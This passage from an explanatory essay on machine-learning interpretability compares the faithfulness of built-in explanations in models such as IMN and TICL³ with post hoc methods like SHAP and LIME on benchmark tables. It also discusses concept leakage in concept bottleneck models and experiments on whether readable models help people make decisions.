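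Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models is a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model works on new patients, or harder for doctors to make good decisions with it. The pneumonia case concerns the first of these problems. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

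### What the coefficients leave out

A person reading an explanation may want to know how the model reached its score, or what would happen if a feature changed. In a purely additive model, the same curve shows both, because changing one feature affects only its own term, but in a locally linear network, an explanation of the score may not show what a change would do.

IMN's contributions, w_j·x_j, and the intercept add up exactly to the score. Kadra and colleagues interpret each contribution as the importance of its feature because they calculate that setting feature j to zero would change the score by that contribution. But their calculation holds the coefficients fixed. In the network, the hypernetwork also receives feature j, so changing it can change every coefficient. Many other sets of coefficients could have given the same prediction.

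TICL³ has the same gap for a different reason. Each case's rule depends on which neighbours the pretrained network finds. Suppose an applicant has three late payments, and each adds 0.05 to the default score among similar applicants aged about 30 but 0.02 among those aged about 60. If age has a coefficient of zero in both rules, the explanation would attribute none of the score to age in either case. But changing the applicant's age from 30 to 60, with the same intercept, would lower the score from 0.15 to 0.06 above its baseline.

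Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They add that the coefficients explain the score before the model clips and rescales it into a probability. A small change in a case can also bring in different neighbours and abruptly change the explanation.

The faster variant of TICL³ is an extreme example of the problem. Its explanations gave no feature any weight for 73.3 per cent of artificial cases. Its predictions for those cases could still differ, because the pretrained network selected which ready-made linear rules to blend and each rule had its own intercept. On these artificial tasks the variant was right 71.0 per cent of the time, against 70.6 per cent for the main version, so its accuracy evidently didn't depend on having a usable explanation.

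### Built-in and post hoc explanations on benchmarks

Kadra and colleagues compared IMN with eight other sources of explanations on three artificial datasets, using five measures of quality. IMN and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works on any model, each had the best score in seven of the 15 tests, counting ties. They conclude from this that IMN is as interpretable as the leading explanation methods.

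Five of IMN's seven wins, including two it shared with Kernel SHAP, came on the linear dataset, where an ordinary linear regression would have been enough. The table shows faithfulness, which measures how closely the credit given to each feature matches the effect of removing that feature. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | Linear data | Piecewise data | Non-linear data |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMN | 0.987 | 0.841 | 0.621 |
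| Kernel SHAP | 0.981 | 0.990 | 0.970 |
| LIME | 0.882 | 0.929 | 0.796 |

On non-linear data, the post hoc methods Kernel SHAP and LIME both described TabResNet, a black box, more faithfully than IMN's own coefficients described IMN. This is expected if the coefficients change when a feature changes.

IMN did better on other measures. It had the lowest "infidelity", a measure of how badly the credits predict the model's response to disturbed inputs, on both the non-linear and the piecewise data. Another measure, Shapley correlation, favours Kernel SHAP by design, because it scores agreement with the values that Kernel SHAP estimates. On one of the 15 tests, a baseline that assigned importance at random came first, so not every measure can separate good explanations from bad ones.

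The methods also rank features differently on real data. On the census dataset, IMN ranked capital gains first, whereas SHAP, applied to TabResNet, ranked them ninth. Either two networks with the same backbone relied on very different features, or at least one of the rankings is misleading.

Eisenberg and colleagues tested TICL³ on four artificial tasks for which they knew the relevant features. In the first three, one of 11 features acts as a switch between two rules. In the first task, for example, the outcome depends on the product of two features when the switch is negative and on the squares of four others when it isn't. The fourth task has 50 features and two hidden groups of cases, with two relevant features in each group. Every method could select as many features as were relevant. The table gives the F1 score of each selection and the score expected from choosing at random, which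 is calculated from the number of relevant features.

| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TICL³ | 0.512 | 0.540 | 0.554 | 0.548 |
| EBM | 0.439 | 0.361 | 0.494 | 0.541 |
| LIME | 0.517 | 0.640 | 0.713 | 0.964 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.525 | 0.616 | 0.689 | 0.556 |
| Random choice | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.04 |

TICL³ had the best average of the interpretable models, but four post hoc methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, beat it on all four tasks. On the third task, TICL³ scored only 0.10 above random choice. Slopes are a poor guide to squared features, because the effect of a squared feature rises on both sides of zero and can cancel out among the neighbours. The switch is also hard to detect if all the neighbours are on the same side of it.

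The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the post hoc methods explained TabICLv2, the black box that TICL³ is built on. Eisenberg and colleagues include these methods only for reference because their scores don't determine any prediction. But someone who wants to know which genes matter for a disease may not care whether the scores determine the predictions. For this purpose, TabICLv2 with LIME did better, and TabICLv2 was also more accurate on the real datasets.

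In a second experiment, the researchers used every method to explain TICL³ itself on ten real datasets. The table gives the deletion score, which is higher if the predicted probability falls steadily as the top-ranked features are removed. The next column shows how often a simple linear classifier could reproduce TICL³'s prediction from only the ten highest-ranked features of each case.

| Explanation | Deletion score | Predictions reproduced | Time per case |
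|---|---|---|---|
| TICL³'s own coefficients | 0.470 | 88.6% | 0.03 s |
| LIME | 0.449 | 81.3% | 14.6 s |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.384 | 70.8% | 53.7 s |
| REAL-X | 0.534 | 50.0% | 0.03 s |

Of the ten methods in the experiment, TICL³'s own coefficients reproduced the largest share of predictions and had the second-highest deletion score. REAL-X, a separate network trained to pick out important features, had the highest deletion score. A post hoc method can therefore predict the effect of removing features better than the coefficients that produced the model's prediction. This is probably because TICL³ chooses new neighbours after each replacement, and the coefficients contain no information about that choice.

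Neither measure is conclusive. Even a tiny fall in probability gives a high deletion score if it is steady. The linear classifier may have learned from *which* features each explanation kept, as well as from their values, and the researchers ran no test to rule this out.

The difference in speed also depends on how many cases need explaining. REAL-X takes 71 seconds to train on each dataset before it can explain anything, and the quickest trained explainer takes 41. For 50 cases, TICL³ took 1.35 seconds in total, while the fastest post hoc method took 42.4. Over a million cases, the training time would hardly matter.

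### Concept leakage

Concept bottleneck models, which predict from scores on named concepts, can give misleading explanations because of concept leakage. A score is usually a number between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no, so it can carry information unrelated to the concept.

A bird classifier that identifies species only from its scores for wing colour and beak shape shouldn't be able to separate two red-winged species that differ only in tail length. But if training rewards it for naming the right species, it may learn to score "red wings" at 0.98 for birds with short tails and 0.92 for birds with long ones. The final layer can then separate the species with a cut-off at 0.95. Accuracy rises and both scores look right to a person, yet the explanation gives wing colour as the reason for a decision that depended on tail length.

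Leakage therefore makes the performance loss from a concept bottleneck look smaller than it is. The linear bottlenecks that classified photographs well using terms from Roman law are an extreme case, because their scores carried all the information needed for classification even though the terms had no meaningful connection to the photographs.

Researchers can check for leakage by rounding every score to 0 or 1 before the final layer. In the bird example, 0.98 and 0.92 both become 1, and the classifier can no longer tell the species apart. A large drop in accuracy after rounding suggests leakage, although rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty, such as whether a half-hidden wing is red. Researchers can also have a person correct the scores. If the person changes 0.92 to 1 because the wings are red, the model will switch to the wrong species. A model that gets worse when people give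 it the correct concepts is probably using the scores to carry information other than those concepts.

### Whether people decide better

Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help the person who sees it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether interpretability helps people in a series of randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. The participants saw models that made identical predictions but differed in the number of input features and in whether their workings were visible, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation and not from the model's accuracy.

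Participants who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when that would have helped. When the model made a large mistake, participants who could see its workings were less able to notice and correct it, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

In these experiments, readable models improved only people's ability to predict the model's output. They didn't help people catch mistakes, which is one of the main benefits that supporters claim. This weakens the case that readable models lead to better decisions. It also weakens a common way of testing explanations, asking people to predict a model's output. The two-rule model won such a test with data scientists in the FICO contest, but that doesn't show that lenders would make better decisions with it.

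However, the experiments concern people who use one prediction at a time. Rudin's power engineers instead studied a whole model at length, knew the subject well and were looking for errors in the data. Someone with that much time and knowledge may well benefit from a formula that distracts people making quick decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also compared showing people a model's workings with hiding them, so their results don't show whether people would do better with a built-in formula or with a post hoc explanation of a black box.
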